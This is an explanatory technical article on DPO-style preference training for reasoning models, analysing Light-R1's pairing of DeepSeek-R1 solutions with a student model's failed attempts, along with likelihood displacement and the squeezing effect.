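# Preference optimisation for reasoning models with teacher-written chosen answers and student-written rejected answers

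## Preference pairs and how a reasoning model learns from them

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a problem, a chosen answer that training should make more likely, and a rejected answer that training should make less likely. The method was first developed for matters of taste, where people read two replies from a chatbot and marked the one they liked better. In mathematics, a computer can do the marking by comparing the last line of an answer with a known solution. Training on preference pairs therefore takes fairly little extra work for reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before giving an answer.

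The two answers in a pair can come from different models. When a small model, the student, gets a problem wrong, its attempt can serve as the rejected answer, while a much stronger model, the teacher, solves the same problem to supply the chosen one. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a student this way with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. But a student that fails once will often succeed on another try, so its own correct solution could be the chosen answer instead, and it is not obvious which of the two is the better target.

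### Reasoning traces, distillation and checking

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If $x$ is the problem and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability that a model $\pi$ writes exactly that answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the problem and on everything written so far:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

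Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. All the training methods below use this sum.

A reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or long chain of thought, and special markers usually separate it from the answer. Models learn this behaviour in training. 360ZhiNao's model card *Light-R1-32B* reports that the developers had trained the model to reason only on mathematics and that it did not always reason on other requests, so they made the opening marker a fixed part of every prompt. Traces can be very long, and some of the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues collected from their student ran to 32,000 tokens or more.

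The usual way to get a small model to reason is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. When a stronger model wrote those answers, SFT becomes a form of distillation, the transfer of ability from a teacher to a student. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, spell out the connection. Suppose the aim is to bring the student's distribution over whole answers, $p_S$, close to the teacher's, $p_T$. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

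$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_{y}p_T(y\mid x)\,\big[\log p_T(y\mid x)-\log p_S(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training the student does not change the $\log p_T$ term, so we can drop it. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so we approximate the full distribution with one answer $\hat y$ sampled from the teacher. This leaves $-\log p_S(\hat y\mid x)$, the ordinary SFT loss. DeepSeek made this recipe popular in January 2025 by fine-tuning small open models on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and many open projects copied it.

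A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is right before it goes into a training set, by comparing the final answer with the known correct one. It normally ignores the working, so a trace with faulty reasoning passes if its final answer is correct. It also marks some correct answers wrong. Wen and colleagues checked by hand the problems on which a model had never succeeded, and found that for over half of them the listed answer was either wrong or in a form their checker could not handle. A solution marked wrong on a very hard problem is therefore sometimes correct.

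The pass rate is the share of a model's sampled answers to a problem that are correct. Sampling is partly random, so a model's answers to the same problem vary, and three correct answers in ten tries make a pass rate of 0.3. The rate depends on both the model and the problem. On the same problem, the student's pass rate may be 0.1 and the teacher's 0.9. Most benchmark scores are average pass rates. A common benchmark in this literature is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Wen and colleagues saw scores for the same model move by more than 3 points between runs when they sampled 16 or fewer answers per problem, and by about 1 point with 64, so a gain of a point or two may be noise.

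### What a model misses when it only copies

During SFT the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but when it later solves a problem alone, it has to predict from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. According to *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), once the student makes an error, it has to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training data, and further errors follow.

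Yan and colleagues measured how far a distilled student drifts from its teacher. They took a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 teacher solutions and had it solve the same problems again, cutting it off at one and a half times the length of the teacher's solution. The longer the teacher's solution, the more often the student hit the limit. In a later, larger run, 15,000 of 50,000 attempts hit it. This shows that the student strays, but it is weaker evidence of how much the straying hurts accuracy, because a long solution can still be correct.

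Their attempted fix suggests that the harm was modest, at least for a student that was already strong. They let the student begin a solution, cut it at a random point, had the teacher finish it, and trained on 7,700 of the results. The AIME 2025 score rose from 74.2 to 74.8, and the AIME 2024 score stayed at 83.3. When they trained only on the teacher's part of each solution, the scores fell to 72.3 and 80.8. They took this as evidence that the student's own text matters.

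*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes the stronger argument that under ordinary SFT a model never learns to recover from failure. That seems too strong for reasoning traces, since a teacher that reasons at length will often make a mistake, notice it and backtrack, and the student can learn to copy the backtracking. But the student only sees recoveries from the teacher's mistakes, so if it habitually mixes up two formulas, it learns little about correcting that mistake from a teacher that never makes it.

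SFT has another limitation, separate from drift. Its loss has a single term, which only raises the probability of the given answer. Because probabilities must sum to one, all other answers become slightly less likely, but nothing in the data identifies the particular wrong answer that this student keeps giving. A preference pair with a student-written rejected answer identifies that mistake.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

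*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loss from which most later preference losses derive. Earlier preference training first fitted a separate reward model to people's choices, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well under it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both stages with a single loss on a fixed set of pairs. Lambert's *Lecture 6* goes through the algebra line by line.

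Start from what reinforcement learning would try to achieve. Let $\pi$ be the student and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before this stage of training, usually the SFT model. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for an answer; for mathematics, think of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The aim is a high average reward without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

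The number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log w(x,y)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the reference model's probability for an answer, scaled up according to the reward. These weights would form a probability distribution if they summed to one over all answers. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them do so, and the expression becomes a KL divergence plus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are identical, so the best possible student is

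$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimum reweights the reference model's own answers by reward. For a problem with a 0-or-1 reward and a reference pass rate of 0.10, setting $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ relative to each wrong one, which raises the pass rate to about 0.45. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the pass rate exceeds 0.99. Real training on a finite set of pairs falls well short of this optimum. Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, a solution to which the reference model gives practically no probability needs an enormous factor before it appears at all.

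Next, solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely. The second term is infeasible to compute because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

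Pairs get rid of it. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, puts the probability that $y^{+}$ beats $y^{-}$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both answers belong to the same problem, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Putting the student in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^{*}$ and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

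$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each answer under the student and one for each under the reference. The student generates no new answers during training.

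The gradient tells what one step of training does. With $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^{-})-\hat r_\theta(x,y^{+})\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The $\sigma$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start the student and the reference are the same model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. The weight shrinks as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises above the rejected answer's, and grows towards 1 if it falls below. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

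A larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task. To bring a pair's weight down from 0.5 to 0.27, the two log-ratios must move apart by $1/\beta$, which is 10 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 2 when $\beta = 0.5$. A gap of 10 is large for a chatbot reply of a hundred tokens, but training can produce it in a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens with an average shift of only 0.001 per token.

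The Bradley–Terry model allows the better answer to lose sometimes, as happens in chat when people disagree. In verified mathematics with one pair per problem, the chosen answer always wins, so the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two answers becomes. In practice, the learning rate and the length of training therefore limit how far the student moves, along with $\beta$. Because the loss depends only on the gap, the chosen answer can also become less likely as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Researchers call this effect likelihood displacement.

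A rejected trace may contain forty sound steps and one bad one, but the loss lowers the probability of the whole trace, with no information about where it went wrong. If the chosen and rejected answers open with exactly the same words, the increase for one and the decrease for the other cancel over that opening. They don't cancel when the teacher and student word the same step differently, which happens often.

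### Who writes the two answers

Text is on-policy if the current student wrote it, and off-policy if another model or an older version of the student wrote it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey built around this distinction, separates it from the distinction between offline and online training, which concerns whether the data set is fixed or grows during training. The survey describes a trade-off in which off-policy text can show a model solutions it would not reliably reach by itself, while on-policy text covers the situations the model gets into, including its own mistakes.

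The two distinctions get confused in DPO. Developers usually sample the student once, before training begins, so after the first update those samples come from an older version of the student. Most people still call them on-policy. Wen and colleagues used the more precise term "semi-on-policy" for their mixture of student-written rejected answers and teacher-written chosen ones.

There are four common ways to source a pair:

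| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Example | Provenance when training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Student | DeepSeek-R1's correct solution against the student's failed attempt | Chosen off-policy, rejected on-policy |
| Teacher | Teacher | A correct and an incorrect solution, both by DeepSeek-R1 | Both off-policy |
| Student | Student | A correct and an incorrect attempt by the student | Both on-policy |
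| Another, stronger model | Another, weaker model | An answer by Qwen3-32B against one by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B | Both off-policy |

Rafailov and colleagues had in mind pairs in which the student writes both answers, with two answers sampled from the SFT model and people choosing between them. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) instead takes both answers from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, whose output the student had already learned from. Pairs with one answer from a strong outside model and one from a weak outside model come from work on delta learning. As Lambert summarises it, the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them.

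In theory, DPO is less suited to pairs in which the student did not write both answers, because it measures every answer against the reference model and its loss behaves best when that model could plausibly have written both. For answers written by other models, Rafailov and colleagues advised first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. A student that has been through SFT on its teacher's traces has, in effect, already done this step.

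A teacher's correct solution and a student's failed attempt differ in vocabulary, layout and length as well as correctness, and the loss does not separate these differences. Training can therefore raise the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the student's partly by making the student write more like the teacher. When the student writes both answers, much of the stylistic difference disappears, so correctness accounts for more of what remains, but the pair can't contain a solution that the student was unable to find.

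### One pair, from sampling to training file

An example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. The correct answer is 33. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the order that 360ZhiNao describes for Light-R1.

The developer first samples the fine-tuned student eight times. Suppose two attempts end in 33, five in 37 and one in 41. The verifier compares each final answer with 33 and passes two, so the student's pass rate on this problem is 0.25. The attempt that ended in 41 did not account for numbers divisible by both 4 and 6. The five that ended in 37 accounted for this overlap, but used multiples of 24 instead of multiples of 12. Any of the six failures can serve as the rejected answer. In this example, the developer picks one that ended in 37.

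Then sample the teacher on the same problem, check its answer in the same way, and keep a solution that passes. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, asks for a file in which each entry has three fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6? |
| Chosen | Multiples of 4: 25. Multiples of 6: 16. Some numbers are on both lists, so I must subtract those once. Are they the multiples of 24? Wait, 12 is on both lists too. So they are the multiples of 12, and there are 8. 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. Answer: 33. |
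| Rejected | There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Numbers divisible by both are divisible by 4 × 6 = 24, and there are 4 of those. 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. Answer: 37. |

A real entry would be thousands of tokens long and include the markers around the reasoning. It doesn't have to record who wrote each answer, what the pass rate was, or that the mistake is in the step "4 × 6 = 24".

Suppose the reference model gives the teacher's correct, chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the student's wrong, rejected answer −45. The rejected answer is far likelier, as expected, because the student wrote it. This gap doesn't affect the loss, because both implicit rewards begin at zero, which makes the initial loss 0.69. Some steps later, the student gives the chosen answer −118 and the rejected one −53. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are now 0.2 and −0.8, the margin between them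 is 1.0, and the loss on this pair has fallen to 0.31. Hugging Face's trainer logs averages of these rewards and their margin during training. Most of the margin in this example comes from the lower probability of the rejected answer, which Hugging Face says is also typical in practice. The rejected answer is still far likelier than the chosen one, even though the loss has more than halved.

The student's two correct attempts have gone unused. Either could have been the chosen answer, which would have taken no teacher time and been in the student's own words.

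## Light-R1: the student's mistakes paired with DeepSeek-R1's solutions

Light-R1 also left the student's correct attempts unused and took DeepSeek-R1's solutions as the chosen answers. 360ZhiNao, the language-model group of the Chinese company Qihoo 360, released the model on 4 March 2025. The group's target was DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which scored 72.6 on AIME 2024 but whose training data DeepSeek kept private. The best open reproduction of that size on 360ZhiNao's list had reached 66.0.

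Light-R1-32B started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that did not write long reasoning traces. Its training consisted of two rounds of SFT, one round of preference training, and a last step that merged several versions of the model. The final model scored 76.6.

### Two rounds of imitation first

The problems came mostly from public mathematics collections. Nearly three quarters of the released examples are from OpenR1-Math-220k, which already supplies two to four R1 traces per problem. 360ZhiNao removed problems that matched AIME 2024, AIME 2025 or other common tests, and kept R1 solutions that passed a verifier. To rate difficulty, the developers had DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, attempt each problem. Filtering on these ratings left about 76,000 examples for the first round. DeepScaleR has about a twentieth of the student's parameters, so the problems rated hard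 at this stage were hard for a much weaker model than the student.

The second round used about 3,000 examples, which 360ZhiNao describes only as more difficult and mostly filtered from the first set. Fine-tuning on these examples, without any preference pairs, improved even DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had already trained. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 72.6 to 77.9 and its AIME 2025 score from 54.9 to 67.5.

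The developers stopped the first round after four passes through the data and the second after eight, according to Volcengine's *8卡H20复现Light-R1实测记录*, an engineer's account of rerunning the recipe on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. The rerun made only four passes in the second round, and by the last one the average loss was already 0.15 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for each token of R1's solutions. The engineer suspected overfitting. Either way, the student was already familiar with R1's way of writing when preference training began, at least on problems it had trained on.

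### Making the pairs

360ZhiNao then followed the steps of the counting example, with the model from the second SFT round as the student and R1 as the teacher. In version 1 of their paper, Wen and colleagues list three kinds of failure they selected: answers that were too long, answers that were too short, and answers with correct reasoning but a wrong result.

Including both long and short failures probably helps. If every rejected answer were too long, length alone would distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one in almost every pair, and training could lower the loss just by making the student's answers shorter. Short failures make length a less reliable signal, though how much less depends on the proportion of short to long failures.

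Wrong answers that follow correct reasoning are an odder choice for the rejected side. DPO does not single out the faulty step, so if a trace reasons correctly for 10,000 tokens and makes a mistake in the last line, the student may mostly learn to prefer R1's phrasing of the same argument and learn little about the mistake.

The released set contains 3,000 pairs. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), which uses the set in its experiments, reports a lot of noise in it. Removing repeated problems and pairs whose two answers reached the same final result left 1,659 pairs.

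The repeated problems may be harmless. The first two entries that Volcengine prints share a problem about a line tangent to two curves, which would happen if a developer paired two failed attempts with R1's solution. Pairs with matching final results are harder to explain, because the results should differ if the verifier passes one answer and fails the other. Perhaps the verifier misread some results, or the developers rejected those answers for another fault, such as length. Either way, the pair trains the student towards R1's text and away from its own, although neither answer is more correct. The two filters together removed 45% of the set, so pairs with matching results made up less than that.

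### Settings and cost

Preference training used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a twentieth of the rate in the second SFT round and a hundredth of the rate in the first. Each update used 16 pairs, so one pass through 3,000 pairs takes about 188 updates. Wen and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and maximum length for every stage, but do not list $\beta$. 360ZhiNao gives the loss as "DPO(or NCA)". NCA sets the implicit reward of each answer separately. 360ZhiNao does not say which loss produced the published scores.

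The maximum length was 32,000 tokens, up from 20,000 during SFT. Some of the student's failures ran at least that long, and cutting them short would have removed the fault that made them useful. But preference training at this length takes a lot of memory, because every pair sends two long answers through two models. To fit the training in memory, the developers used sequence parallelism, which splits each answer across several GPUs.

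*360-LLaMA-Factory* (Zou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, which cuts each answer into equal segments and gives one to each GPU in a group. With eight GPUs, each holds 4,000 tokens of a 32,000-token answer. The GPUs can't work independently, because a token's prediction depends on earlier tokens that may be on another GPU. The model links tokens in a step called attention, which the software can carry out in two ways. In Ring-Attention, the GPUs pass data around a circle until each has compared its segment with all the others. In DeepSpeed-Ulysses, they swap data so that each GPU briefly holds the entire answer but computes only some of the attention heads, the units that run in parallel within the step.

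The loss needs care too. For SFT, each GPU can compute the loss on its own segment, and the total is the sum. This fails for DPO because of the function $\sigma$. Suppose the first half of a pair contributes 0.6 to the margin between the implicit rewards and the second half 0.4. The loss should be

$$-\log\sigma(0.6+0.4)=0.31,$$

but adding up the losses on the two halves gives $0.44+0.51=0.95$. Zou and colleagues therefore add up each of the four log-probabilities across the GPUs first, and apply $\sigma$ once at the end. They also warn that one standard PyTorch function for such sums gives the right total but the wrong gradient, too small by a factor equal to the number of GPUs in the group. A developer who looked only at the loss would not notice.

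360ZhiNao estimates that all of the training takes less than six hours on 12 machines with Nvidia H800 GPUs and costs about $1,000. With the usual eight GPUs per machine, that is at most 576 GPU-hours at about $1.74 each. The estimate excludes the cost of generating R1's solutions and sampling the student. The time and cost also depend on the hardware. On Volcengine's eight H20s, the two SFT rounds alone took more than five days and cost about twice 360ZhiNao's estimate for all of the training.

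### What the preference stage added

360ZhiNao published scores after every stage, each averaged over 64 runs. The last column shows GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, a subject the training data did not cover.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.6 | 13.6 | 48.8 |
| After the first SFT round | 69.0 | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| After the second SFT round | 73.0 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
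| After preference training | 75.8 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| After merging (Light-R1-32B) | 76.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for comparison | 72.6 | 54.9 | 62.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from imitation through SFT, which accounts for 56.4 of the 59.2 points that the student gained on AIME 2024 before merging. Before any training on preference pairs, the student already matched DeepSeek's distilled model on that exam and led it by more than 9 points on AIME 2025.

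Preference training then raised the AIME 2024 score by 2.8 points, a little less than one problem out of 30, and lowered the AIME 2025 score by 0.9 points. If we treat the one-point variation between runs at 64 samples as a standard deviation, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The gain on AIME 2024 is two standard deviations, which is some evidence of a real improvement, while the loss on AIME 2025 is less than one. Averaged over both exams, the gain is about 1 point, with a standard deviation of about 1 point.

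Even this understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for random variation in sampling answers. Retraining the model on reshuffled data would also change the result, as would testing it on a different set of 30 problems. Preference training showed no gain on AIME 2025, the cleaner of the two tests. That exam took place in February 2025, after Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had been released, so neither model could have been trained on its problems.

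The second SFT round lowered the student's GPQA Diamond score by 3.7 points, which 360ZhiNao attributes to forgetting. Preference training then recovered 1.2 of those points.

Wen and colleagues did not use preference pairs for the other models in the series. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model and a second 32-billion-parameter model, both built on DeepSeek's distilled models, only with SFT on the 3,000 hard examples. The 14-billion-parameter model had SFT and then reinforcement learning, and they report that it scored 74.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.2 on AIME 2025.

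### Merging, and the pairs with missing markers

Light-R1-32B's headline score of 76.6 comes from a merged model, made by combining the weights of several models without further training. Merging can work when the models were trained from the same parent model, since their weights then differ only slightly. Wen and colleagues cite TIES-merging, which discards each model's smallest changes from the parent's weights, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight are mostly positive or mostly negative, and averages the changes with that sign.

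360ZhiNao merged the model from the second SFT round with the preference-trained model that scored 75.8 on AIME 2024 and another preference-trained model that scored 74.7. The merged model beat the best published score among the three by 0.8 points on AIME 2024 and by 0.3 on AIME 2025. Both margins are within the noise. Merging may have kept the gain on AIME 2024 and undone the loss on AIME 2025, but that loss may have been only noise.

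The two preference-trained models differ in one detail of their data. In one version, apparently the one that scored 74.7, the rejected answers were missing their special tokens, which include the markers around the reasoning. This mistake is easy to make because software that converts a model's output back into text often drops special tokens by default.

It lets the student lower the loss without learning any mathematics. After SFT, the student opens almost every answer with the marker, so any other opening has a tiny probability under the reference model, and training can reduce it further. With $\beta=0.1$, dividing that probability by 22,000 widens the margin by 1.0, as much as all the training in the counting example did. Making other openings less likely is useless in practice, because Light-R1's prompt already contains the opening marker.

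360ZhiNao noted that this version still improved on the SFT model by 1.7 points, despite the flaw. The flawed pairs may have taught the model something useful, or they may have taught it nothing, since 1.7 points is close to what chance alone could produce. Two runs on nearly the same data ended 1.1 points apart, which gives a rough idea of how much the results of preference training can vary.

The rejected answers in Volcengine's printed entries also lack the opening marker, while the chosen ones have it. These entries may come from the flawed version, or the marker may have been part of the prompt when the developers sampled the student. In the second case, the better version would have the same mismatch at its first token. The engineer also tried the preference stage and wrote only that the results fell short of expectations. This rerun used fewer passes of SFT than the original and has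 no published score, so it provides little evidence about the pairs.

### Contrast or more imitation

The 2.8 points, if real, may come from the R1 solutions rather than the student's mistakes. Every pair contains an R1 solution, and SFT would also raise its probability. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO almost reduces to SFT on the chosen answers when those answers stay fixed and the current student writes new rejected answers throughout training.

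The gradient makes this plausible. At the first step, every pair has weight one half, so for a given problem, the average update points in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y^{+}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y^{-}\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero because it equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta$, and the probabilities of all answers always sum to one. Pushing down random samples of the student's own writing therefore contributes nothing to the update on average. Only the first term remains, which is the SFT update.

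Light-R1's rejected answers were not random samples, because the developers kept only wrong ones. Let $p$ be the student's pass rate on the problem. Averaged over wrong answers alone, the second term becomes $\nabla\log(1-p)$, and subtracting it adds

$$-\nabla\log(1-p)=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla\log p$$

to the update. So the rejected answers do contribute something: they push the student's own pass rate up. How hard they push depends on the problem. The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1 when the student succeeds half the time and about 0.05 when it succeeds one time in twenty. On problems that the student almost never solves, its mistakes add very little on average, and the pair works mostly as one more R1 solution to imitate.

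This argument describes only the first step of DPO and would need changes for NCA. It also averages over every wrong answer the student might give, whereas the released set has only one or a few per problem, picked for particular faults. Training makes those particular answers less likely, and if many of them share a habit, such as rambling until the token limit, the student may well learn to stop doing it.

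To test whether the rejected answers helped, one could train the model from the second SFT round on the chosen answers alone, for the same number of updates. If it also gained 2.8 points on AIME 2024, the rejected answers would have added nothing. 360ZhiNao's table of stages doesn't include this comparison. There is some indirect evidence that the mistakes helped. The student had already been through the 3,000 hard solutions eight times, and the developers presumably stopped there because further passes no longer improved it. If so, the gain is less likely to have come from more imitation of similar text.

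### The claim about hard problems

Wen and colleagues took the chosen answers from R1 because, they say, answers from a stronger model worked better on hard mathematics than pairs in which the student had written both sides. This claim matters most for anyone choosing between a teacher's solution and the student's own, but versions 1 and 2 of the paper have no table to support it. In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2025, they credit the gradual increase in difficulty and the several stages of training, and do not mention where the chosen answers came from.

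The developers may well have seen such a difference, but it would have to be large to show up on AIME. The whole preference stage raised the average score on the two exams by only about 1 point, so the effect of changing one half of each pair would probably be indistinguishable from noise unless student-written pairs seriously hurt performance.

A clean comparison of R1's solutions with the student's own correct answers would change only the chosen answers and keep the problems, the rejected answers, the number of pairs and the loss the same. That is possible only on problems that the student has solved at least once. If the developers instead built each set from whatever problems were available, the R1 pairs would have included harder problems that the student never solved. R1's solutions could then have given better results because they covered more problems, even if they were no better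 as targets on the problems that both sets shared.

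## Losses that keep the chosen answer likely: NCA and anchored preference optimisation

360ZhiNao gave Light-R1's loss as "DPO(or NCA)". The choice matters because DPO can make the teacher's answer less likely during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 30 and the rejected answer's falls by 90, the loss drops exactly as much as if the chosen answer's had risen by 30 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 30.

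### When both answers become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures displacement by comparing the chosen answers' average log-probability before and after training. If this average falls, other answers must have become more likely. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

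They showed both kinds with one-token answers. They trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No", and at the worst point the probability of "Yes" had fallen from 0.99 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. When they trained the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained probability.

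A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, so displacement can be harmless there too. If training on the counting example makes the teacher's text less likely and the student's own two correct solutions more likely, the pass rate rises. If the student never solves a problem, it has no correct solutions of its own to become more likely, so most of the lost probability likely goes to wrong answers other than the rejected one. Displacement should therefore do the most harm on the hard problems where a teacher is most useful.

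Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the two answers. After reading each token, a model computes a hidden embedding, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. If the chosen and rejected answers produce similar embeddings, pushing one down drags the other with it. Their measure of this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), adds up the embeddings $h$ over each answer and compares the sums:

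$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h^{+}_k,\ \sum_k h^{-}_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{+}_k\Big\|^2$$

They sorted a chat data set by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, though it rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict these changes.

The score also depends on the lengths of the answers. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different answers were positive. If they all had the same positive value $c$, the score would be $c\,L^{+}(L^{-}-L^{+})$, where $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The score would then be positive whenever the rejected answer was longer, regardless of its content. Some of Light-R1's rejected answers ran to 32,000 tokens, so the chosen answers in those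 pairs were probably at greater risk of becoming less likely than those paired with short rejected answers.

Differences in wording between the chosen and rejected answers help keep the chosen answer likely. Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs that each model had written itself. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after training. When they used pairs that other models had written and people had labelled, the chosen answers became more likely and the problem disappeared. A teacher's correct solution and a student's failure usually differ in both wording and result, which should protect the chosen answer. However, repeated SFT on the teacher's traces removes some of that protection by making the student write more like the teacher.

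### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse the problem through how a model assigns probabilities. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the logits of tokens that were already likely rise most.

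Suppose there are three tokens. The student's habitual choice, A, has probability 0.90, the teacher's choice, B, has 0.09, and C has 0.01. The table shows the result of one step of size 1 against C and of the same step against A.

| Token | Before | After pushing down C | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (student's habit) | 0.90 | 0.956 | 0.882 |
| B (teacher's choice) | 0.09 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
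| C | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the unlikely token C also halves the probability of B, which the step did not target. The lost probability goes to A. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of B slightly.

This explains why a teacher's answer is at risk of losing probability and why student-written rejected answers reduce that risk. Where the teacher's wording differs from the student's, the teacher's token is usually in B's position, with little probability to lose and a likelier rival beside it. A student's own failed answer consists mostly of tokens like A, which are fairly safe to push down at first. But once training has made the rejected answer unlikely, its tokens are in C's position, and every further push causes squeezing. In a real model the two answers soon diverge, so pushing on one affects the other only through shared weights, less directly than the table suggests.

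Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using chat pairs written by other models or people. Under DPO, the chosen answer, the rejected answer and various rephrasings of both all became less likely, while the tokens that the model already ranked first became more likely. The total log-probability of these top-ranked tokens over an answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a bigger rise than SFT had given the chosen answers.

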